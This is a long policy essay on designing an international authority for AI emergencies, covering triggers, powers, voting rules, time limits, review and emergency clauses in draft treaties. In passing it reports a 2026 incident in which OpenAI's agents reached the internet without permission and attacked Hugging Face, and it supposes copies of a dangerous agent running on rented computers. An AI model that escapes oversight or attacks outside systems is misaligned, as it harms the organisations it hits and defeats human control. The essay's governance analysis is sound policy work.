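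In 2023, the political scientist Robert Trager and several colleagues proposed an international body that would set standards and certify whether each state enforces them on its own companies. Other states could refuse to import products that rely on AI from an uncertified country, or to sell that country the chips it needs. This leaves coercion to governments, which already have the means, and the body would not have to inspect companies itself. But certification examines how a country regulates in ordinary times, so it would do little about an attack that lasts a few days.

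Other campaigners want prohibitions in place before any disaster. In September 2025, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. The campaign says more than 300 prominent people support it. With less than a month until the deadline, governments have not agreed on such limits. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license AI systems before companies build them. He also calls for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.

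The case for acting first is strongest if the harm could be irreversible, because a treaty adopted afterwards would be useless. A ban would also reduce the need for officials to improvise. But somebody would have to check that companies obeyed it, and the United States and China would have to agree to it, so it would face the same two obstacles as an agency.

President Trump rejects the whole approach. On 22 September he told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that governments should build up their own expertise and institutions and share best practices. This position is reasonable in one respect, because the American government can reach American developers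 within hours and no UN body has comparable power or technical knowledge. The June order also shows the problem with it, because one government cut off users around the world, gave no reasons in its letter and answered to none of the other governments concerned.

### Whether an AI body could repeat WHO's path

An international AI body with good information could probably issue public alerts, as WHO did in March 2003, but it could not yet bypass an affected government, as WHO did that April, and then win its members' approval.

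The first difficulty is getting information. SARS patients turned up in hospitals in several countries, so no government could hide the disease for long, but much of what goes wrong with an AI model happens on its developer's own computers. The Hugging Face break-in became public because it had an outside victim, which announced it before the developer knew that its agents were responsible. The warning signs of May and June had no such victim, and the public learned of them only when OpenAI described them in August. An AI body could collect reports from companies that suffer attacks, security firms, national institutes and employees. WHO collected unofficial reports of disease in a similar way, but its network had been running for five years when SARS appeared.

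Private ownership of AI systems is less of an obstacle to issuing warnings about them than to halting them. WHO addressed hospitals and travellers directly, and an AI body could advise businesses to stop using a model or cloud providers to stop running it. Toronto's experience suggests that such advice could be costly to the company concerned even if nobody had to follow it. But only the developer, its suppliers or its government can stop a training run, and if a developer has let people download a model, nobody can recall all the copies.

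An AI emergency may also move faster than an epidemic. SARS spread slowly enough for an alert to make a difference within a week. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July and had finished their attack on Hugging Face by 13 July, so even the oil-sharing scheme's eight-day timetable would have been too slow. But more than three weeks passed between the alarm of 27 June and the day OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. A duty to report the first alarm might have helped during that time, whereas faster voting by governments would not have.

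Governments also lack a shared view of the harm. Everyone could count SARS deaths, and no state saw a benefit in the virus. AI brings large benefits, and experts disagree about the danger. Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders warned in July that progress could outrun human control. Delangue, whose company was the victim, told the Security Council that fear was a poor basis for decisions and that the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI. Officials and Anthropic disagreed even about how serious a single flaw in Fable's safeguards was. An alert from an AI body would start the same argument unless governments had already agreed on how to measure severity.

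The largest difference is that WHO's warnings placed no burden on most of its powerful members, while an AI body's measures would mainly burden the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. Kreuder-Sonnen's condition that the strongest members must at least tacitly consent was fairly easy to meet in 2003 but would be very hard to meet now. China speaks more warmly of international cooperation than the United States does, but Wilkinson and colleagues think it cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models and training methods.

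The US and Chinese governments might both consent if they felt threatened by the same thing, such as a terrorist group with a powerful model or AI agents that companies no longer controlled. Before President Xi Jinping visited Washington on 24 September, the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. That could give the two most important governments early warning, but every other country would depend on what they chose to pass on.

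## Triggers, powers and voting rules for an AI authority

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to open a channel between their governments for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, reported that the channel had no starting date and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The founders of an international AI authority would have to settle such points in advance, along with who may declare an emergency, what the authority can then do and whose votes can stop it.

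### Choosing a trigger

Founders can define a trigger, the condition that switches emergency powers on, in three main ways:

| Trigger | Earlier example | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable threshold | The 7% loss of supply in the oil-sharing scheme | The number measures the wrong thing, as WHO's influenza scale did by tracking spread but not severity | Harm below the line, or of a kind nobody measures |
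| A list of incident types | The nuclear accident convention of 1986 | Trivial cases that fit the description | New kinds of incident, or cases that the state concerned decides not to count |
| Expert judgement | WHO's emergency declarations | Unfamiliar threats that experts overestimate | Cases where experts fear governments' anger, as with Ebola in 2014 |

AI has no measure as simple as a loss of oil supply. The most popular candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and authorities can track the specialised chips needed for training because few companies make them.

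*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed draft agreements and found proposed compute limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. This suggests that little is known about where the danger begins. Defenders of these limits usually claim only that they help regulators choose which models to test. Transformer's late-2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made that case and said that computing power alone should not determine whether a company may release a model.

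The main weakness of such a limit is that algorithms improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be matched with a tenth as many in about two years and a hundredth in just over four. One invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold.

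A fixed limit therefore allows more capable models every year, while a limit low enough to prevent this would also cover many harmless models. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, but research is much harder to define and police than chips.

Progress may also be speeding up. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The acceleration is clear only if one counts Anthropic's more advanced unreleased models. A trigger tied to a model's release would therefore come too late for any danger that arose inside the company before then. A limit on the size of training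 runs would not have given warning of the July break-in either, because it does not measure how the resulting model behaves.

Evaluations, which test what a model can do, measure danger more directly. But small changes in a test's wording can alter the results considerably, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot certify a system as safe. METR says that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous, because answering questions about biology is different from helping a novice build a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would convince any policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether novices could build a weapon with a model's help. Such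 a trial would suit a decision about releasing a model better than a decision that has to be made overnight.

Counting incidents avoids these problems, but the counts are too broad. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites a database in which recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 to over 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. Some of that increase must reflect wider use of AI and more press attention, and the categories range from security to privacy and transparency. An authority can therefore learn very little from a rising total, though it may learn a lot from a single report of the right type.

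Companies could also report figures about their own work. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed measuring how much of its research AI carries out, how well it supervises its AI agents and how it divides its computing power, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The company said its model Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, and its monitors had blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions. A sudden jump in either figure could prompt an inquiry, but for now Anthropic defines and calculates these measures itself.

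No single trigger is good enough, so an authority should use different ones for different purposes. Computing power can determine which developers have to register. Those developers should have to report a short list of incident types within hours, including an AI system reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's staff noticed such an incident in late May 2026, and they didn't need a theory of risk to recognise it. Declaring an emergency would still require judgement, but any member should be able to demand a decision within days, as IEA members can.

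### Separating the finding from the decision

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research, but nobody outside the company has the authority to decide whether it has been crossed. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from METR's report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

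An emergency decision involves establishing the facts, declaring that they amount to an emergency, and using a power. Founders can give these three steps to different people. In the oil scheme and at the OPCW, officials only establish the facts. WHO's Director-General also declares the emergency, but leaves the response to governments.

Scholefield and colleagues would have national AI safety institutes decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. If it does, governments would have to ensure that its development pauses. The institutes are the right choice for the technical work, but whether a risk is unacceptable is partly a political judgement. Experts have no special authority on such judgements, as Heath argued about WHO. It would be better for the institutes to report what a model did and whether its safeguards held, and for a political body to decide whether that justifies a halt.

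An institute may get full access only to models that companies in its own country develop. American officials would then usually assess American companies, and other governments would have to trust their findings. Including experts from at least one foreign institute in each assessment would make the results more credible, though security rules would limit what those experts could see. Chatham House warns that the institutes would also need political legitimacy and stable funding to act in a crisis.

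The MIRI draft gives more of these tasks to a single technical body under a Director-General, which would monitor training runs, judge whether a model's behaviour was worrying and order a pause. This would be fast, but governments refused to give the UN Secretary-General a much weaker combination of roles in the Emergency Platform. Separating the tasks need not cause much delay. For most of the time lost before the Hugging Face attack, people at OpenAI had warning signs and kept them inside the company.

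### A ladder of powers

An AI authority's powers could range from a public warning to an order to stop:

| Power | Legal basis | Technical means | Is existing consent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public alert | A mandate to publish warnings | Reports from victims, security firms, institutes and employees | Yes, because no developer has to do anything |
| Compulsory information | National laws, or a treaty requiring them | Secure channels, and staff who can interpret technical records | Partly, because California and the EU can already demand some information |
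| Inspection | A treaty, or the developer's agreement | Access to models, records, staff and data centres | Only where a developer invites inspectors |
| Recommended pause | A mandate to give advice | A credible assessment of the danger | Yes, because nobody has to comply |
| Binding temporary halt | A treaty backed by national law, or a Security Council decision | Knowledge of where the chips are, and a reliable way to stop them | No, though a government can act against its own companies |

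It is easier to authorise an AI body to recommend a pause than to inspect a developer, even though a pause may cost the developer more. The body could therefore start with alerts and recommendations while governments negotiated over stronger powers. The IAEA phased in its 1990s reforms in a similar way, starting with the measures that were easier to authorise. But few people would follow the AI body's advice unless it knew enough to be right.

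An authority can get some of that knowledge by inspecting a company at the company's invitation. Anthropic let METR see test scores for unreleased models and interview its researchers, and left METR free to reach its own conclusions. But Anthropic redacted a lot, including some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risks. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help competitors go faster. That is a fair reason to keep details from the public, but a weaker one for letting the company choose which details to withhold. An authority with a legal right to inspect could make that choice itself.

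The MIRI draft borrows its compulsory inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention's "challenge inspection". A government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The MIRI draft reverses this rule by requiring the consensus of a council that at first has only two members, the United States and China, so either could block any inspection on its own territory. Even the Convention's stronger rule has been hard to use, since no OPCW member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first quarter-century.

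A large training run is probably the easiest thing for an authority to halt, because it requires thousands of expensive chips in places with an obvious power supply. The MIRI draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to reach the draft's absolute limit of 10²⁴. Owners could probably evade remote monitoring that uses today's technology, so inspectors would have to be on site at first.

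Stopping a finished model is harder. Chatham House wants developers to build in "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it starts to produce dangerous output, and "kill switches", which shut it down. These would work only on systems the developer still controls, and national law would have to require developers to use them when the authority ordered it. Halting one test for three days does a company little harm, but withdrawing a product can disrupt millions of people, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. The authority's founders could reasonably let officials order a test halt on their own but require a vote to withdraw a product.

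### Who votes, and what happens if they disagree

Every voting rule has a default outcome for when members cannot agree. The Security Council takes no action, whereas under the oil scheme the measure goes ahead.

In a council of two members who must both agree, the default outcome stands whenever they disagree. If the United States and China both had to approve a halt, either could block one on its own companies, and if both had to agree to lift a halt, either could prolong one on the other's companies. Neither rule seems acceptable for a long halt. A better arrangement would let officials order a halt of a few days and require a vote to extend it. Alerts and requests for information should stand unless members reverse them, because an authority can correct a mistaken warning, even if some of the damage remains.

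Governments also have to choose between a worldwide body and a small group of countries. The World Internet Conference report, whose contributors are mainly from Chinese institutions, favours a system centred on the United Nations. That would give a say to countries that use AI but do not build the most advanced models. Chatham House thinks consensus-based forums are too slow for an emergency, although they help governments agree beforehand on common terms and on limits that nobody should cross.

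A club of countries could start sooner and offer its members access to advanced chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes letting countries import these chips only if an international agency certifies their AI rules. Many stages of the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, so a few governments could enforce this. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the need for chips. The plan would also make other countries dependent on the club in ordinary times as well as in emergencies.

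The MIRI draft treaty is an extreme example of control by a small club of states. Any country could join, but only members of the Executive Council would vote. The Council could amend the treaty by its own consensus, so the United States and China could rewrite every other party's obligations. A state that objected could leave only after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Even the Security Council, which has ten elected members, met strong resistance when it began making general law.

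A small council could take urgent decisions without having all the power. The wider membership could elect some of the council's members, receive the evidence behind each measure and keep the sole right to amend the treaty. Reserving amendments to the wider membership would slow permanent changes, but those do not need to happen within hours.

### Emergency clauses in the published drafts

An early draft by Miotti and Wasil (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, called for a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. Its parties would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the limit on computing power. Other researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite think such limits may need revising every couple of months. The two proposals from 2025 allow faster changes:

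| Clause | Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Strict oversight above a level that safety institutes set | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval required from 10²² |
| Ordinary changes to the limit | The institutes revise it | The technical body proposes changes, and any Council member can veto them |
| Emergency changes | No separate procedure | The Director-General can act at once, for 30 days |
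| Stopping a training run | States must ensure a pause if the institutes find unacceptable risk | The technical body can order a pause |
| Use of force | None proposed | Any party may act against a suspected project |
| Essential members | The United States and China | The United States and China, which form the first Council |

The conditional treaty is a list of recommended provisions, not a full legal text. It may not need a special procedure, since the institutes could tighten the limit whenever they agreed. But the list does not set out how they would reach agreement or what would happen if the American and Chinese institutes drew opposite conclusions about the same model. Such a disagreement would probably keep them from tightening the limit in an emergency.

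The MIRI draft has the clearer emergency clause. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limit on training, the size at which a chip cluster must be monitored, or the boundary of forbidden research. After 30 days, the change lapses unless the Council approves it. The Director-General can therefore respond to a new algorithm without having the power to rewrite the treaty.

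The clause is seriously ambiguous. An urgent change stays in force for 30 days, but another clause lets any Council member veto the technical body's decisions, although the drafters' notes say that rapid decisions must survive a veto. So it is unclear whether China, for example, could cancel an urgent change on its first day. If it could, the Director-General would have little power against either of the governments that matter most. Negotiators should resolve this before an emergency, because during one each side would find a clause to support its position.

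The draft gives governments its most extreme emergency power. Any party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and, as a rule, a last resort. The Council would review them afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a ruling against itself.

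Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and it is very hard to describe training a model as an armed attack. A private agreement could hardly make it lawful to bomb a country that never joined. The drafters reply that governments would do this anyway, and that written conditions would restrain them. That may be true, but the clause would also give a ready-made justification to a state that wanted to attack a rival's data centres.

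### Whether the United States and China would sign

The obvious objection is that the United States and China, the two main AI powers, would never agree to such an authority. President Trump has rejected international control of AI, and China is unlikely to let inspectors see its models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger, but this assumes that leaders will adopt MIRI's view of the danger, which many experts do not share.

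Arms control shows that rivals can accept inspections without trusting each other, if each wants to limit what the other can build. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory for decades, then accepted them in its 1987 treaty with the United States on intermediate-range missiles. Under a later treaty on long-range weapons, the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections within a few years. The United States and China could likewise come to want limits on each other's AI. Such agreements can still break down, however, and the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

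The incident channel is a more modest sign that the two governments will cooperate where it suits them. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their proposed agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, and a channel with a defined trigger would be a sensible first stage. Other countries could ask that the two governments be required to pass on warnings that affect them.

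Much of the ladder does not require the United States or China to sign a treaty. Willing countries could set up a body that publishes alerts, recommends pauses and collects reports under those countries' laws. Developers could also invite its inspectors in. It would have no right to enter an American or Chinese data centre, but it could still warn hospitals and banks about a dangerous system.

The objection is right about binding halts. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Washington and Beijing would therefore each want proof that the other had stopped, which would require inspections that neither now accepts. Until both accept inspections, only the two governments themselves can order their own developers to stop.

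## Time limits, review and later approval

Founders who let officials halt a training run for a few days must also decide what happens afterwards. A measure can continue by default, as Resolution 1373 does, or end unless enough members vote to keep it.

American law shows why this choice matters. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let the two houses of Congress end a president's emergency by majority vote, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way. Congress then changed the act, and a president can now veto a vote to end an emergency. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border to get money for a wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued. Weitzman (2021) argues that the changed procedure undermined the whole statute.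 The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants every renewal to require Congress's approval and to last no more than a year.

Regular votes can make renewal routine, though. Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948, and its parliament can renew it by simple majority any number of times.

### Escalating majorities

The American law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed a stricter rule after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority of the legislature voted to extend it for about two months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

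Ackerman expects the rising threshold to make emergencies milder as well as shorter. A government that will soon need its opponents' votes has a reason to use its powers carefully. The threshold also helps legislators who supported the emergency in the first panic to oppose it later, because they can say that they have already voted for it twice and that it has gone on long enough.

Under South Africa's constitution, a bare majority can approve the first few months of an emergency, but each later extension needs a 60% majority.

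### A hypothetical council of 40 members

Suppose an AI authority has a council of 40 states with one vote each. After a serious incident, the authority's officials halt a class of training runs. The council votes on the halt according to Ackerman's timetable, and 26 members support it every time.

| Period | Votes needed | Result with 26 in favour | Members who could end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
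| First week | None | Officials act alone | None |
| Next two months | 21 (more than 50%) | Continues | 20 |
| Two months after that | 24 (60%) | Continues | 17 |
| Two months after that | 28 (70%) | Lapses | 13 |
| Each later two months | 32 (80%) | No vote, as the halt has lapsed | 9 |

The halt therefore lasts a little over four months. If the charter instead required 60% of members to end a halt, the 14 opponents would be ten votes short and the halt would continue. Even if support fell to 17 members, the other 23 could not end it. Germany has a weaker form of this rule. Its "state of defence", which covers an armed attack on the country, lasts until both houses of parliament vote by majority to end it.

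The thresholds in the example count all 40 members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against renewal. That would make a big difference in international organisations, where many governments prefer not to take sides. The OPCW's 2018 decision to name users of chemical weapons would have failed even the first test in the table, because fewer than half of its members voted for it.

### When nine members can end a necessary halt

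One objection is that nine of the 40 members could end a halt that the world still needed just by waiting. Those nine might be the governments that host the restricted developers, along with a few close allies.

Ackerman's reasoning makes this objection stronger for AI than for terrorism. He assumes that an attack like the one on 11 September cannot destroy the state, so he sees a government that stays too strong for too long as the greater danger. But he accepts that much wider powers may be reasonable when a country is fighting for its existence. People who think AI could cause human extinction would say it is a threat of that kind.

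Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object that Ackerman's proposal grants powers that are too broad and is "short when it needs to be long". In their view, preventing attacks depends largely on dull, constant work such as collating information. They also worry that repeated votes could polarise a legislature and draw undecided members to the larger side, though they admit nobody can know this in advance. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's own diagnosis rules out his remedy.

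The point about constant work is right, but founders can address it by writing routine duties, such as registering developers and reporting incidents, into the treaty. Only halts would then need renewal under the rising thresholds.

The worry about nine opponents has other answers. They would gain their veto only after about six months, which gives governments time to negotiate a lasting rule. Supporters who are a few votes short can narrow the halt, for example by exempting smaller training runs. Any government can also keep a halt in force on its own territory, though this helps little if the leading developers are elsewhere.

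Founders could also stop the escalator at 70%, so that ending a halt would always take at least 13 members. Ackerman would probably not object, since he wrote in The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details". 70% seems the better ceiling for the largest training runs, because ending a necessary halt could do irreversible harm, while continuing a mistaken one would mostly waste time and money.

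Supporters of a halt might try to avoid the rising thresholds by letting it lapse and declaring a new one the next day with 21 votes. Ackerman's answer is to lower the threshold as gradually as it rose. A council that had just failed to reach the 70% needed to renew a halt would need 28 votes to start another, or would have to wait for the requirement to fall. This could make it harder to respond to a different danger that appeared in the meantime.

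A government can also avoid strict emergency rules by using a looser law. When COVID-19 arrived, South Africa declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead of a state of emergency under its constitution. A minister extended the declaration month by month for about two years. An AI charter should therefore apply its time limits to every order to stop work on a model, whatever the authority calls the order.

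### Reasons, reviewers and secret data

A council can't judge a halt if only the officials who ordered it know the facts. Ackerman thinks rising thresholds make this problem worse, because a government that needs its opponents' votes has more reason to hide its mistakes. He would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give those committees complete and immediate access to documents. The committees would report to the legislature before each vote, in secret if necessary.

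In an AI council, the equivalent would be a committee on which members that voted against the halt hold most of the seats. Some of them might care more about seeing a rival's training methods than about checking the authority's work, so the committee should see the evidence of danger, and only a small independent staff should see the technical details behind it.

The public needs less detail but still needs reasons. On the day of a halt, the authority should publish what happened, which systems the order covers and what would end the halt. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 contained no reasons.

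Secrecy should also have time limits. Ackerman points out that some secrets lose their value within a week and others keep it much longer. The authority could publish a flaw in a model's safeguards once the developer had repaired it, but a training method might be worth keeping secret for years. Chatham House asks companies to share information unless it has national security or competition implications. That exception is much too wide for a mandatory system, because nearly everything about an advanced model has such implications.

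A better rule would let reviewers see whatever they need on the developer's premises and keep the model there. The authority would record who had seen what and could use the information only to deal with the emergency. National laws would have to make leaks a crime.

Firms and states also need an independent reviewer to hear their complaints. The Security Council's Ombudsperson became effective once a recommendation to remove a name from the sanctions list would stand unless every member opposed it. A reviewer of AI halts should have similar power, a right to demand evidence, and a mandate that lasts at least as long as the halt. It should also decide within days, since even a short halt can be expensive.

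In *Legality in a Time of Emergency*, the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus explains why a weak reviewer can be worse than none. He calls a situation without any law a "black hole", and one with only the appearance of legal protection a "grey hole". He considers grey holes more harmful because they let a government claim to be respecting the law. A reviewer who could read only the authority's own summary of the evidence would create a grey hole.

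If the reviewer finds that a halt was unjustified, the authority should lift it and publish a correction. Compensation is harder to settle. Ackerman thinks justice requires the government to fully compensate innocent people it detained, but an AI company could claim billions for profits it might have made. A reasonable compromise would cover direct costs, such as idle computers, but not lost profits. A state whose hospitals lost access to a model could also claim its direct costs.

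The charter would have to set up a claims tribunal, because international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. The authority should pay claims from a reserve that its members fund. If officials had to pay for honest mistakes themselves, they would probably wait too long to act.

An inquiry should follow every halt. Ackerman wants a committee under opposition control to publish a report within a year of the emergency's end. Chatham House suggests that the network of AI safety institutes or the UN's scientific panel could audit what worked and what didn't. The institutes will often have supplied the findings behind a halt, so they would be checking their own work. The UN panel is a better choice, provided it has the right to see the records. The authority's head should not choose the reviewers, as WHO's Director-General did for the review of the 2009 influenza response. Members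 should also be able to demand an inquiry into an emergency that the authority missed.

### Acts outside the listed powers

An authority may face a danger that its founders did not foresee. Suppose copies of a dangerous AI agent are running on rented computers in several countries. The authority's charter lets officials halt training but gives them no power over companies that rent out computers. The Director-General still orders those companies to disconnect the machines.

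The law professor Oren Gross (2003) thinks officials who break a rule in an emergency should do so openly and let the public judge them afterwards. His example is police who torture a prisoner to find a bomb. He argues that the law should ban torture without exception and that officers who use it must admit what they did. The public might then punish them or forgive them, for example through a law that protects them from prosecution. Even if the public approves, the victim can receive compensation. Since officials can't be sure of approval, they have a strong reason to break the rule only in extreme cases.

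Gross prefers this to writing exceptions into the law because exceptions spread. Until the 1973 war, for example, Israel's government used its power to issue emergency regulations fairly sparingly and mainly for security. From 1974 it used the power almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. If the law never permits the act, people can forgive one breach without changing the rule.

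Dyzenhaus believes that the law can and should govern emergencies. He fears that officials will face no legal limits once anyone accepts that they may step outside the law. Ackerman similarly worries that officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue will stir up more fear to keep their freedom.

Westbrook (2019), in *Legality and Morality in International Law*, applies Gross's idea to relations between states, with other governments in place of the public. The United States bombed a Syrian airfield in 2017 after a chemical attack, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. Most international lawyers considered the strikes unlawful. But more than 30 other governments expressed support for the 2018 strikes, and only twelve called them unlawful. Westbrook thinks the supporters were approving a justified breach of the ban on force, and that this protects the ban better than reinterpreting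 it to permit such strikes would.

The example fits Gross's model only partly, because none of the three governments admitted breaking the law, and Britain insisted that the 2018 strikes were legal. Many of the governments' supporters were their allies, and no procedure required anyone to approve or reject the strikes. Westbrook acknowledges that such power may go unchecked.

McCardle's *Extra-Positive Legal Measures* takes a position between those of Gross and Dyzenhaus. Under this position, a government could sometimes act against the written law, but only if a court found the act consistent with fundamental constitutional principles. An AI authority would need its own court for this, since the International Court of Justice often takes years to decide a case.

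Gross is right that officials should admit when they have exceeded their powers, which WHO's officials did not do in 2003. Dyzenhaus is also right that somebody must be able to stop such an act under rules set beforehand. Founders can meet both conditions if the charter requires officials to admit such acts and sets out what happens next.

### A clause for later approval

For the hypothetical council of 40, the clause might read:

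1. Notice: If the Director-General takes a measure that this charter does not authorise, to prevent grave and imminent harm, the Director-General must inform every member and the independent reviewer within 24 hours. The notice must admit that the charter does not authorise the measure, and give the reasons and evidence.
2. Deadline: The council must vote within seven days.
3. Lapse: The measure ends after seven days unless at least 24 members approve it. Approval lasts for up to 60 days. The council may extend it once, with 28 votes.
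4. Limits: The measure must be reversible. It may not involve armed force, change this charter or prevent review.
5. Permanence: Approval does not create a lasting power. Only an amendment that members ratify can do that. Until then, the Director-General may repeat the same kind of measure only if 32 members agree beforehand.

The first vote requires 60% because members never agreed to the power when they joined. The measure must be reversible because letting it lapse would not undo permanent damage. In the example, the Director-General could order the rented computers disconnected but not erased.

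The International Court of Justice has held that following the correct procedure cannot make an act lawful if it exceeds an organisation's powers. But states would have accepted this clause's procedure in the treaty itself, so the council's approval would have a legal basis that WHO's 2003 resolutions lacked. A measure would also end if members ignored it, so their silence would no longer be ambiguous.

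Gross could object that the clause turns a breach of the law into one more legal power, which officials will learn to use. The fifth paragraph is meant to prevent that by requiring 80% for a second use. Governments often say that an emergency measure sets no precedent, as Belgium and three others did over Russia's frozen assets, but unlike the 80% requirement, such statements do not stop anyone from repeating the measure.

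One drawback is that ratifying an amendment can take years, during which nine members could block a measure that had worked well the first time. That seems acceptable for a power that nobody has agreed to make permanent. Members who expect to need it again can start negotiating at once.

### Who gains from a permanent emergency

The greatest danger of emergency powers over AI is that they could become permanent and leave a few governments or companies in control of the technology. An epidemic is over when people stop infecting one another, but AI has no such end point. Models keep improving, so officials could always point to a new risk, often citing evidence they could not publish.

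Ackerman saw this problem in counterterrorism, where security services always describe threats as serious and their reports are secret. He would therefore allow an emergency to be declared only after an actual attack. For AI that could be too late, but officials should at least have to identify a particular incident or test result. The council should ask at each renewal whether the danger this revealed still exists.

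A halt also affects some competitors more than others. A company that has already trained a powerful model can keep selling it while its rivals are forbidden to catch up. A government might support a halt and quietly exempt its own military projects. The authority would hold every developer's secrets and might be able to switch off their chips, so whoever controlled it could build the most advanced AI and forbid everyone else from doing so. The 26 supporters in the example might then have selfish reasons to keep renewing the halt.

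In ancient Rome, one of the two consuls, the city's chief magistrates, could appoint a dictator in a crisis for up to six months, but could not appoint himself. Ackerman reports that Rome had about ninety dictators over three centuries and that none broke the six-month limit. An AI charter could likewise keep those who call a halt from gaining by it. It could forbid any member to continue training that the halt bans elsewhere, including in secret military projects. The authority itself should not train advanced models. Inspectors would have to check the military projects too, which governments would strongly resist, but without those inspections a member could use a halt to get ahead of its rivals.

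Officials should not be able to use an emergency to change the rules that would end it. Ackerman would bar them from altering the basic laws on how state institutions work. In the collection by Heupel and colleagues, Patberg adds that an emergency clause can authorise narrow measures but should not give governments an open-ended mandate to build new institutions. Most of the bodies that European governments created during the euro crisis became permanent.

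An AI authority could also fail by being too weak, and on present evidence this is the more likely failure at the start. Strict time limits need not weaken it in the first week, when officials could act without a vote, because the limits would matter months later, after the authority had had time to explain its actions.

Those who still want a halt that lasts for decades should have to win it through a treaty that national parliaments can debate and reject. A permanent ban could concentrate power just as much as an endless emergency, so the treaty would need a date for review and the same prohibition on secret exemptions.
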